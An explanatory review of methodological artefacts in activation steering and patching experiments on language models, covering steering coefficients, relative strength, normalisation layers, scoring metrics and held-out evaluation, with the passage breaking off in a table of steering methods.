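# Methodological artefacts in activation steering and patching experiments on language models

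## What steering and patching experiments do, and what an artefact is

Activation steering and activation patching both change some of the numbers that a language model computes on the way from a prompt to its next word. Steering adds a vector to those numbers, while patching replaces some of them with values saved from a run on another prompt. If the output changes, researchers take this as evidence about how the model works, for example that a certain direction represents flattery or that a certain component picks the right name out of a sentence. Steering also has a practical use, since it can make a model refuse more or flatter less without retraining.

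But outputs also change for less interesting reasons. A large enough change to a model's activations in almost any direction will disrupt the model, and a badly chosen metric can make that disruption look like success. Telling these cases apart requires knowing roughly what is inside the model and exactly what the experimenter did to it.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which is 4,096 numbers long in Meta's Llama 2 7B, and every layer adds its output to it. The residual stream begins as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token, and ends as the vector from which the model computes its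 prediction. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and layers affect one another only through what they add to it and read from it. An activation is any vector that the model computes at one layer and token position, such as the residual stream after layer 13 or the output of a single component.

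Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and a head moves information between tokens: it takes something from the residual stream at one position and adds it to the stream at a later one. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network of the ordinary kind) works on one position at a time and has no access to the others. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the residual stream h after layer ℓ is

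h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output) + (MLP output).

In most current designs, each block takes as input a copy of the residual stream that a normalisation layer has rescaled to a standard size. Another normalisation follows the last layer. A final matrix then turns the vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit does not change them.

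Experimenters read or change an activation with a hook, a piece of code attached to a chosen point in the model's computation. Each time the model reaches that point, the hook receives the activation and either saves it or returns a changed version for the rest of the model to use. The weights don't change. In *Implementing activation steering*, a tutorial for beginners, the main part of a steering hook is a single line that returns the module's output plus a vector. If an experimenter forgets to remove a steering hook, it also steers the next run, which may be the baseline that was meant to be unsteered.

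### The steering rule

Steering replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and the coefficient α sets the strength and sign of the push. The tutorial gets its v by running the model on the word "Love", running it again on "Hate", and subtracting the second activation from the first. In its illustrative output, adding this vector makes the model finish "I think dogs are" with praise, and subtracting it produces disgust.

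A single pair of words is a noisy source, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. The usual remedy is to average over many pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built the version that most later work starts from, contrastive activation addition or CAA. They took multiple-choice questions with two options, one of which showed a behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) while the other showed its opposite. Each question went through the model twice, once with the letter of the first kind of answer at the end and once with the other letter. The steering vector is the mean difference between the activations at the position of that letter:

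v = (1/N) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻),

with N the number of questions, a⁺ the activation on the answer that shows the behaviour and a⁻ the activation on the answer that does not. Since the two prompts share everything except the last letter, most of what has nothing to do with the behaviour cancels out. The letters themselves do leave a trace: the team found that activations on "A" always separate from activations on "B". A dataset whose sycophantic answer was nearly always "A" would therefore give a vector for the letter as much as for the behaviour.

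During steering, the team added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. In one example, they told Llama 2 7B Chat that people should eat only dessert. With a coefficient of 2 at layer 13, the model called it a great idea, and with −2 it declined to recommend the diet. On 50 held-out questions about corrigibility (whether the model consents to being changed), the 13B model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with a coefficient of +1 and 0.45 with −1. Positive steering does not always raise the probability of the target answer. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered the same model's average from 0.63 to 0.60, and negative steering lowered it to 0.56.

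CAA is still in use. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied it to four models and seven behaviours with the same mean-difference formula, after rescaling the vectors within each layer to a common length. The rescaling matters because the coefficient alone does not determine how strongly the vector changes the activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes in its appendix that the length of the residual stream vector varies a good deal with depth and between model families, so the same α can be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another. A better measure is relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activation it is added to.

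### A patching experiment, step by step

Patching needs a task with a clear right answer. A popular one comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so they named the task indirect object identification.

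They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive value means that the model gives the correct name a higher probability. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56. In a single sentence, that difference would make the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (e to the power 3.56). The subtraction cancels the effect of any component that raises the logits of all names equally because a name should come next.

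Suppose someone wants to know which heads matter for the choice between the names. The experiment takes three runs, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes as follows.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and hooks save the output of every head.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes an altered prompt. Zhang and Nanda exchanged the second "John" for "Mary", which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", and the difference between "Mary" and "John" should turn negative.
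3. In the patched run, the model processes the altered prompt again, but a hook overwrites the output of one head with the output saved from the clean run. Everything downstream of that head then computes with the replacement.

If the patched run moves back towards "Mary", the head evidently carried some of the information that separates the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda express the movement as a fraction:

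recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is a logit difference. Zero means that the patch did nothing and one means that it restored the clean result in full. With invented figures: if the clean run scores 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run −1.4, the recovery is 2.1 divided by 7, or 0.3. The experimenter repeats the patched run for each of the 144 heads and draws a map of the results. Maps like this, together with more selective interventions, led Wang and colleagues to a circuit of 26 heads for the task.

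Denoising, used here, puts clean activations into the corrupted run. Noising does the reverse, putting corrupted activations into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two procedures test different things. Denoising tests whether the clean activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether they are necessary to maintain it, so neither result implies the other.

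Both procedures detect only what differs between the prompts. The clean and corrupted sentences above each contain two names, a store and a drink. A head that responds to the presence of a store will probably have much the same output in both runs, so swapping its output will change very little, however much the model relies on that head elsewhere. A map of recoveries therefore applies only to the particular contrast between prompts used to produce it.

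### Three claims that one experiment may have to carry

An artefact is an effect that comes from how the experimenter intervened or measured, and not from the mechanism that the effect is supposed to show. Whether a result counts as an artefact therefore depends on what someone claims on the strength of it, and papers on steering and patching tend to make one of three claims:

- Efficacy: the intervention changes the model's behaviour.
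- Specificity: the change depends on this particular direction or component, and a comparable intervention elsewhere would not produce it.
- Mechanism: the model uses this direction or component in the same way on ordinary inputs, when nobody is interfering.

For someone who only wants a chatbot to refuse more often, it may be enough that the intervention works and its side effects are tolerable. Claims about what a model represents or how it computes depend on the mechanism behind the change in behaviour, and the change itself is weak evidence of that mechanism.

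Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested the claims separately. They gave two models prompts with ten worked examples of a task, then shuffled the answers among the examples so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task. They steered the models on the shuffled prompts with a vector built from the average output of a few attention heads on correct prompts. They scored how far this moved the model towards the right answer, where zero is no improvement and one is the gain from patching in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later layer.

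| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at its working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector for a different task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |
| Steering vector shortened to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Correct prompt's activation patched in at one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |

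Steering worked in both models, so the efficacy claim holds. The specificity claim holds in Llama, where only the right vector helped, but fails in Qwen, where a vector for another task worked at least as well. A random direction did much less in Qwen. The results don't support the mechanism claim in either model. The working vectors were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical difference between the model's own activations on correct and shuffled prompts. When the researchers shortened the vectors to that typical length, they had almost no effect. Inserting the model's natural activation at the same layer also had almost no effect, so the steering did not work by recreating the state that the model normally reaches at that point.

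The experiment tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering was strong there, and the natural state might be spread over several layers or positions. It shows that successful steering at this site was not evidence of having found Llama's internal mechanism for translation, but it does not rule out that Llama has one.

Better evidence for a mechanism would show that later computation uses the edited value according to some rule. Shih and colleagues also produced evidence of this kind. They trained a 7B model to track the state of a small abstract system and write it down after every move, then changed the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed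 the next move, the answer changed to match. However, they had trained this model to keep such a record, and few behaviours of interest have a known rule to check against.

Comparisons between models can also produce artefacts. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered the Qwen3 series towards concepts such as Paris, using one raw coefficient and one fixed layer for all sizes and scoring the probability of the first token. The effect rose steadily from the 0.6-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion one, as it would if steerability emerged with scale. But these settings added a vector whose length varied between 12% and 27% of the residual stream's, with no regular relation to model size. Correcting the units alone removed the trend, as did correcting only the score or only the choice of layer and strength. Steering still had a significant effect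 at every size, and the data do not rule out a moderate increase with scale.

Each of those corrections concerns a decision that somebody has to make in any such experiment, knowingly or by leaving a default in place. The main ones are these:

- Strength: how long the added vector is compared with the activation it joins.
- Normalisation: whether to rescale the vector or the activation, and what the model's own normalisation layers do to the result.
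- Place: the layer, the component and the token positions where the hook acts.
- Replacement value: what a patch puts in, whether an activation from another prompt, an average, zeros or noise.
- Score: a logit difference, a probability, a multiple-choice answer or a rating of free text.
- Comparison: which other runs, directions or components the effect has to beat.

Stating such choices takes little space. The methods section of *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) covers several in a few lines. The vector had unit length and was added at layer 40 at every token position, and the model always chose its most probable next token, so chance played no part in the output. The researchers also ran the whole procedure with a coefficient of zero to check whether their copy of the model still behaved like the one that produced the original responses.

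## How the steering coefficient shapes the result

Researchers usually report steering strength as the coefficient α alone, without the norm of the steering vector v or of the activation it is added to. Activation norms usually grow with depth because every block adds its output to the residual stream.

Suppose v has length 10 and α is 2, so the added vector has length 20. At a layer where activations have a typical length of 50, the relative strength is 0.4. At a later layer where the typical length is 200, it is 0.1, and the experimenter would need a coefficient of 8 to bring it back to 0.4. Someone who tried both layers with α fixed at 2 could easily conclude that the earlier layer matters more for the concept, when the relative strength was simply four times as high there.

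In symbols,

relative strength = |α| × ‖v‖ / r,

where ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector and r is the typical length of an activation at that layer. Raj estimated r as the mean length of unsteered activations on a calibration set. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, divided by the length of the particular activation instead, ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖. This second version makes it plain that a fixed α pushes some tokens harder than others, since activations at the same layer differ in length. Srivastav needed the measure to compare two ways of finding a direction, and matched them on the size of the push and not on the coefficient.

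Matching relative strength takes one division and removes the crudest source of confusion, but it doesn't guarantee an equal effect. Later layers may be much more sensitive to one direction than to another, and an added vector of a given size can turn the activation or mostly lengthen it, depending on the angle between them.

### From a linear response to broken text

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what should happen as α grows in a much simplified model. In this model a single matrix turns the steered vector into logits, with no further layers and no normalisation, so every logit changes in proportion to α. The probability of a token z is then

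p_α(z) = p₀(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p₀(z′) e^(αM(z′)),

where p₀ is the probability without steering and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. M(z) measures how strongly the token goes with the concept. It is the token's average log probability after texts that show the concept, minus its average log probability after texts that do not.

The logits move in straight lines, but the probabilities do not. Here is an invented case with only three possible next tokens, steered towards joy:

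| α | "fine" (M = 0) | "happy" (M = 1) | "ecstatic" (M = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The combined probability of the two joyful tokens rises throughout, from 0.10 to nearly 1, but an experimenter who measured only the probability of "happy" would conclude that steering worked well at a coefficient of 3 and had almost stopped working at 8. In general, a token's probability rises while its M is above the average M over the model's current predictions and falls once that average exceeds it, so only the tokens with the highest M keep rising. The probability of the whole concept follows an S-shaped curve.

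The theory also predicts how much steering damages the model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured this damage by cross-entropy, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. Near α = 0, the increase in cross-entropy is proportional to α². It has no linear term because training has already brought the model to a minimum of this loss, where the slope is zero. Doubling a small coefficient therefore roughly doubles the shift in the logits but quadruples the damage.

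A real transformer has a final normalisation layer, which the simplified model lacks. When α is very large, the added vector is much larger than everything else in the residual stream, so almost nothing except the direction of v remains after normalisation. The logits settle at fixed values that no longer depend on the prompt, and the cross-entropy stops rising.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as expected. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was lowest around α = 0, rose in both directions and then levelled off. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens under joy steering included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". To measure how often a concept appeared in whole answers, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each strength and had another language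 model label them. Most of the resulting curves were S-shaped. Some weren't, because over part of the range the most likely token was a dash or a full stop and the text became incoherent. In the theory, the peak differs for each prompt, so a coefficient tuned on one prompt may be too strong or too weak for the next.

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit and the damage of steering separately. For each question, they took two matched answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. They defined preference as the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, and utility as the log-odds of the summed probabilities, which reflects how likely the model is to give either answer. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference changed almost linearly with small coefficients, then curved and flattened out. Utility was highest near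 zero and declined in both directions before levelling off. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to activations leaving the region that the later layers were trained to handle. Scaling up a fine-tuned change to the weights produced similarly shaped curves, so the pattern is not unique to steering vectors.

The separation matters a lot for anyone who scores steering with a pair of fixed answers. If steering moves the two probabilities from 0.3 each to 0.009 and 0.001, their ratio rises from 1:1 to 9:1, which looks like a strong effect, but the chance that the model gives either answer falls from 60% to 1%.

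The damage is easier to see in free text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries written by thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised chat dialogues, news stories and scientific papers. Each steering vector was a mean difference over 100 contrasting pairs of texts, and they varied the coefficient from −5 to 5.

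Moderate steering worked as intended. In the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment of news summaries rose from −0.08 without steering to 0.20 at a coefficient of 1 and 0.79 at 2. Topic scores also rose up to a coefficient of 2, mostly between 1 and 2. They fell at 5 because the output was barely a summary any more.

The summaries first went wrong by including invented facts that suited the steering target. For example, a model steered towards positive sentiment sometimes added happy events that weren't in the article. Sentiment steering caused this far more often than readability steering, which mainly changes style. At higher strengths, the summaries turned into repeated words associated with the steering direction. The invented facts are the bigger problem for an experimenter, because a fluent summary with a made-up happy ending gets an excellent sentiment score.

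The toxicity scores of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, by contrast, barely moved until the coefficient reached 2. By then the quality of the text had already dropped sharply, and the classifiers were often detecting a loop of toxic words. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which may well be right. But their coefficient multiplies the raw mean difference, whose length can vary between properties and between models. Some of the contrast between toxicity and sentiment could therefore come from differences in the size of the added vector, as could some of their finding that larger models withstand steering better. Comparing relative strengths would help to settle both questions.

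Another way to limit the damage is to steer only when needed. At every step, this method checks how far the activation lies along the line from the negative to the positive examples, and leaves it unchanged if it is already past the average positive example. In a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, this reduced the harm to the text but also weakened the effect. Combining a moderate coefficient with a suitable instruction in the prompt worked better. In Gemma 12B, the combination shifted sentiment by about 0.5 at a coefficient of 0.5, while steering alone needed a coefficient of about 1.5 for the same shift.

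*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found a similar rise and fall across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated each answer for the target trait, coherence and relevance to the question. Trait scores peaked at low to moderate coefficients, while coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at the top of the range. The best coefficient depended on the behaviour. Some formatting habits benefited from stronger steering, but imitations of public figures deteriorated at relatively low coefficients. The separation between positive and negative examples did not predict success, as its correlation with the trait score was −0.045.

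Bas and Novak also report that vectors built from more examples tolerate higher coefficients. This may again be partly an effect of the coefficient's units. An average over N noisy differences has an expected squared length of ‖μ‖² + s²/N, where μ is the true mean difference and s² is the total variance of the noise. More examples therefore give a shorter vector, and Bas and Novak observed that the raw differences shrank as they added data. Without rescaling, a shorter vector needs a larger coefficient to shift the activations by the same amount. More examples may also produce a better direction, but a plot against the raw coefficient cannot separate the two explanations.

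Whether a response curve turns down at high coefficients also depends on the score. Srivastav steered models from one language to another and measured the share of Chinese characters in the output. In the 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, English prompts produced almost no Chinese without steering, but 99.4% Chinese characters with a coefficient of 5 at layer 18. Very strong steering at the last layer could still produce Chinese, but much of it was repetitive. Because a single Chinese character repeated over and over would score 100%, Srivastav also recorded repeated phrases and the variety of tokens.

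*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) argued that much of the work on steering either left out the damage to the model's general performance or measured it in ways that understated it. It proposed running small versions of standard benchmarks and checking how well the steered model predicts good ordinary text.

### One direction, several behaviours

All of these studies assume that a larger coefficient produces more of the same effect, at least until the text becomes incoherent. That assumption fails in two experiments in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026). The hypothesis is that language models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Hewitt tested two parts of it, as described by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. "Intensity as scaling" means that a stronger presence of a concept corresponds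 to a longer vector in the same direction. "Composition as addition" means that a model represents two concepts together as the sum of their vectors.

In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector v₁ and found four coefficients for it. Adding α₁v₁ steered the model for the first task alone, α₂v₁ for the second task alone, and so on for all four. The direction was the same each time, so only the size of the coefficient determined which behaviour appeared. In one of the tasks, negative sentiment, the model had to write a few sentences about, for example, a weekly visit to the corner shop, and a language model judged whether the result was negative.

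In the second experiment, Hewitt used two vectors that each steered the model toward a different task when added alone. When he added both, the model did neither task and instead showed a third, unrelated behaviour.

Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, the method also used to train the models. It adjusts the numbers in the vector little by little to improve an objective. His objective combined a likelihood term, which favours vectors that make example responses for the task more probable, with a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution over next tokens differs from another. The penalty discourages vectors that work by disrupting the model's predictions in general.

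This could be possible because the layers after h + αv are not linear. As α grows, h + αv moves along a straight line, and training can search for a line that passes through a point suited to each of the four tasks. In the three-token example above, "fine", "happy" and "ecstatic" are also each the most likely token at a different strength, but they take over in order of their association with joy, and the four separate tasks have no such order.

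Hewitt rejects the objection that these vectors are unnatural because he had to search for them. The objection holds that a CAA vector has a better claim to reflect something in the model, since it is the mean difference between two sets of activations. Hewitt sees no reason to regard averages as more natural, or the directions from sparse autoencoders (small networks that break activations down into many candidate features). He argues that means of activations in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better with less harm to the text. In his view, anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, though he allows that such a definition may exist.

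Hewitt's reply is persuasive about steering as a tool, because people who steer models cannot dismiss trained vectors if they work better. It is less persuasive about averaged directions as evidence. The CAA formula does not search over behaviours, so nothing in it would select for a line with four different tasks on it, and Hewitt did not exhibit an averaged vector that behaves this way. He also says that his constructions leave room for some directions to be truly linear. Measurements on averaged vectors also suggest fairly orderly behaviour at moderate strength. Braun and colleagues checked whether steering for one of their four properties disturbed the others, and found little effect apart from toxicity steering making the summaries more negative.

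Still, four properties are a small sample of what a model might do, and most studies score only the target behaviour. Hewitt's experiments show that researchers cannot safely extrapolate from one strength or combination of vectors to another. A vector that produces flattery at a relative strength of 0.1 may have a different effect at 0.3, or when someone adds a second vector for honesty. Each strength and combination needs its own test, with scores for more than the intended behaviour.

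### Choosing a coefficient and testing it on new data

Testing many coefficients and reporting the best result tends to overstate the effect of steering. Suppose steering has no effect, and an experimenter tries nine coefficients on the same 100 questions. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the nine errors were independent, the best score would on average be about 7 points too high. Trying each coefficient at all 32 layers makes 288 settings, and the expected error of the best one rises to about 14 points. Scores on the same questions tend to be correlated, so the real inflation is smaller, but it always favours the method. Choosing the setting on one set of questions and measuring its effect on another avoids this bias.

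The choice of coefficient also needs a limit on damage to the output. Without one, researchers will tend to pick whatever strength maximises the score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the strength at which the output starts to degenerate, then searching below it for the coefficient that produces the concept most strongly while keeping cross-entropy within a fixed limit.

Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* followed a stricter version of this plan, using CAA on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility. Raj divided the data for each behaviour into one part for building the vector, a validation set for choosing the settings and a third part for the final test. Raj chose the layer first, based only on behaviour, and then chose the coefficient from nine values from −2 to 2. The chosen coefficient was the one with the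 largest behavioural gain, provided that the model's accuracy on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The lower end of the confidence interval had to stay within this limit, not only the average. If no other coefficient met this condition, Raj used zero, which left the model unsteered.

After that, Raj froze the settings. A failure on the held-out questions counted as a failure, and nobody went back to pick another coefficient.

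The behavioural gains were nearly as large on the test questions as on the validation questions. Over the 109 distinct nonzero settings, the probability of the target answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the test questions, and the rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945. With only nine coefficients to choose from and effects of this size, selection evidently did little to inflate the gains. Raj also compared the settings with random and other control directions, which had almost no effect on average.

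A setting passed if its behavioural gain was reliably above zero on new questions and its scores on all three capability benchmarks stayed within the allowed limits on new items.

| Loss budget | Nonzero settings, out of 56 | Survived both tests | Share of nonzero settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The percentages exclude cases where the procedure selected no steering, which made up more than half of all cases at the 1-point budget. Across all 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, that budget produced a surviving intervention only 16% of the time. Failures were seldom due to a lost behavioural effect, since 23 of the 24 settings kept theirs.

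Two things probably contributed to the failures. First, the procedure selects the strongest effect that still passes, so it tends to choose a coefficient that nearly exhausts the budget, and it favours coefficients whose damage happened to look small on the selection items. This is the selection effect described earlier for behaviour scores, now applied to capability scores. Second, the test is strict. If a steered model were exactly as accurate as the original, but 5% of its answers on a 1,500-question benchmark changed from right to wrong or back, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy would extend to about 1.1 points below zero, and this harmless intervention would fail the 1-point budget. Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate may partly reflect this uncertainty.

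Steering within the budget still reduced performance outside the three benchmarks. At the 3-point settings, perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly a model predicts it) rose by 6.6% on average. Prediction tended to worsen more at higher relative strengths, with a rank correlation of 0.819. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10 points on average, but with only 64 problems per test, the drop was statistically significant in just 14 of 56 cases.

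In free text, only sycophancy responded as intended to both directions of steering. On a scale from 0 to 4, a judge model's average sycophancy score was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Negative steering lowered refusal scores, but positive steering left them slightly below the unsteered level, at 2.51 against 2.62. Steering for hallucination raised the score by about the same amount in both directions. In 12 of the 288 matched sets of answers, at least one answer was unfinished after 4,096 tokens. Raj removed those sets before judging, so the averages leave out some of the most badly broken text. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, under settings that were within the 3-point budget when Raj chose them.

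## Direction, length and normalisation layers

Adding a steering vector to an activation turns it towards the vector's direction and usually makes it longer. Normalisation layers remove the extra length from each block's input, but it remains in the residual stream.

Adding a steering vector of length p at right angles to an activation of length 100 gives a vector of length √(100² + p²), by Pythagoras. The cosine between the result and the steering direction is p divided by this new length, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

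| Length of the push | New length | Cosine with the steering direction | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 111.8 | 0.447 | 26.6° |
| 100 | 141.4 | 0.707 | 45.0° |
| 200 | 223.6 | 0.894 | 63.4° |

When a steering vector is added at right angles to an activation of length 100, increasing the vector's length from 50 to 200 doubles the result's cosine with the steering direction, from 0.45 to 0.89. The length it adds to the activation grows about tenfold, from 11.8 to 123.6. A weak push therefore mostly turns the activation, and strengthening it increasingly adds length instead.

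Real activations are rarely at exact right angles to the steering vector. Adding a steering vector of length 50 to an activation of length 100 gives a length of 132.3 if the cosine between them is 0.5, and 86.6 if it is −0.5. A single vector added at every token position can therefore lengthen some activations and shorten others.

### What the next block receives

Most current models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, use a normalisation layer called RMSNorm, for which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula

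RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = ‖x‖ / √d.

Here d is the number of entries in the vector, g is a list of learned weights, one per entry, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Because the formula divides x by its size, doubling x leaves the output unchanged. The older LayerNorm, used in GPT-2, subtracts the average of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned offset. Doubling the input leaves its output unchanged too, and it removes any part of a steering vector that raises all entries equally. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the outputs of both layers lie on a fixed ellipsoid, however long the input is.

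In a model with 4,096 entries per vector, the normalisation layer's division gives every activation a length of √4,096 = 64 before the learned weights are applied. Without steering, the original content has all of that length. If a steering vector of length 100 is added perpendicular to an activation of length 100, each has a length of 45.3 after the division. If the steering vector has length 200 instead, the original content ends up with a length of 28.6 and the steering vector with 57.2. The residual stream still contains the original activation at full length, but the next block receives it at less than half the length it would have without steering.

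This shrinkage affects everything the activation encodes, including grammar, topic and the facts in the prompt. It doesn't depend on what the steering vector means, since any perpendicular vector of the same length would shrink the original content by the same factor. So if a strongly steered model gets worse at arithmetic, that alone is not evidence of a link between the concept and arithmetic. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives the same effect in video models, where a single very large entry increases the divisor and shrinks all the other entries.

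*Chaos in reason* (2026) writes the derivative of RMSNorm as a projection followed by a division. For a small push, the layer removes the part that lies along the activation and divides the rest by the activation's length (up to the factor √d). This is the mathematical reason for measuring relative strength instead of the raw coefficient. It also means that a small push along the activation itself has no effect on the next block, whatever its relative strength.

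The levelling-off that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived for the final normalisation layer also happens at the input of the next block. Doubling the length of the added steering vector from 100 to 200 raises the steering component of the block's input only from 45.3 to 57.2, and no length can raise it above 64. A response curve that flattens at high coefficients may therefore be caused by normalisation rather than by a limit on how strongly the model can express the concept.

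The normalisation layer's learned weights can also strengthen or weaken a vector, depending on which entries the vector uses. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors, one layer at a time, to improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vectors for layers 23 and 24 did worse than those for neighbouring layers. The researchers traced this to the vectors passing through the normalisation at the input of layer 25.

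### What happens to the extra length

The residual stream keeps the extra length that steering adds. Later blocks receive normalised inputs, which carry no direct information about the stream's length, so these blocks do not scale up their outputs to match. If a later block adds a perpendicular vector of length 20, it turns a stream of length 100 by 11.3 degrees, but a stream of length 223.6 by only 5.1 degrees. Strong steering therefore changes the input to all later computation and also reduces the influence of that computation on the final prediction.

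Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, call this insensitivity to length "layernorm blindness". They offer it as a possible reason why, in five of seven model families, each layer partly cancels what the previous layer wrote. When they doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and the opposition grew almost linearly with the amplification. They suggest that steering may need large coefficients to overcome such corrections. This is plausible, but they amplified the layer's own output rather than adding a concept vector, which later layers may treat differently. Layernorm blindness also can't fully explain the cancellation, because it persists in models that place their normalisation layers elsewhere.

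One such model is Google's Gemma 2, which normalises the output of each attention and MLP block as well as its input:

x_next = x + Norm(Block(Norm(x))).

In the usual design, a steered input can make a block write an unusually long vector, which can partly offset the longer stream or add to the damage. In Gemma 2, a second normalisation keeps the length of each block's output close to a value fixed by its learned weights, so steering can change the output's direction but hardly its length. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises only the output. Its blocks receive the residual stream at its actual length, so lengthening an activation can change what they compute even if its direction stays the same. Results about steering and length in one design may therefore not apply to another.

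### Separating angle from length

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the two effects separately on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, four from the Llama family, two from Qwen 2.5 and one from Gemma 2. For truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment datasets, they built a mean-difference direction from 256 contrasting pairs and rescaled it to length one. They replaced the activation at every token position, using a single hook three quarters of the way through the model.

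They first measured how much activations already vary in length. At the steering layer, the standard deviation of the length at the last prompt token was 6% to 9% of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models, but 53% in Gemma. In all seven models, the spread was smallest after the last block. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute Gemma's wide spread to its extra normalisation layers, whereas Patrawala and colleagues had expected those layers to make the length more predictable. The study included only one Gemma model, so the cause remains open.

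The spread in activation length also depends heavily on which tokens the experimenter counts. Over all prompt tokens, it ranged from 100% to 479% of the mean, largely because the first token in Llama and Qwen models has an exceptionally long activation. Over generated tokens, it was 11% to 21% in the instruction-tuned models and 90% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. A typical length measured over whole prompts may therefore fit few of the tokens the hook will change during generation.

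To find out where the concepts are encoded, Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear classifiers on the raw activation vectors, on the same vectors rescaled to length one, and on their lengths alone. On one of the sentiment datasets in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, these scored 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4%. Across all models and datasets, rescaling never lowered the score by more than 0.9 percentage points, and length alone gave between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. For these concepts, nearly all the information a linear classifier can use is in the direction. Length could still affect the model's output, because it can determine how much later blocks contribute without carrying any information about sentiment.

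The steering comparison used five basic methods:

| Method | The same for every token | Length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Addition (CAA) | Added vector | Changes |
| Addition with length restored | Added vector | Unchanged |
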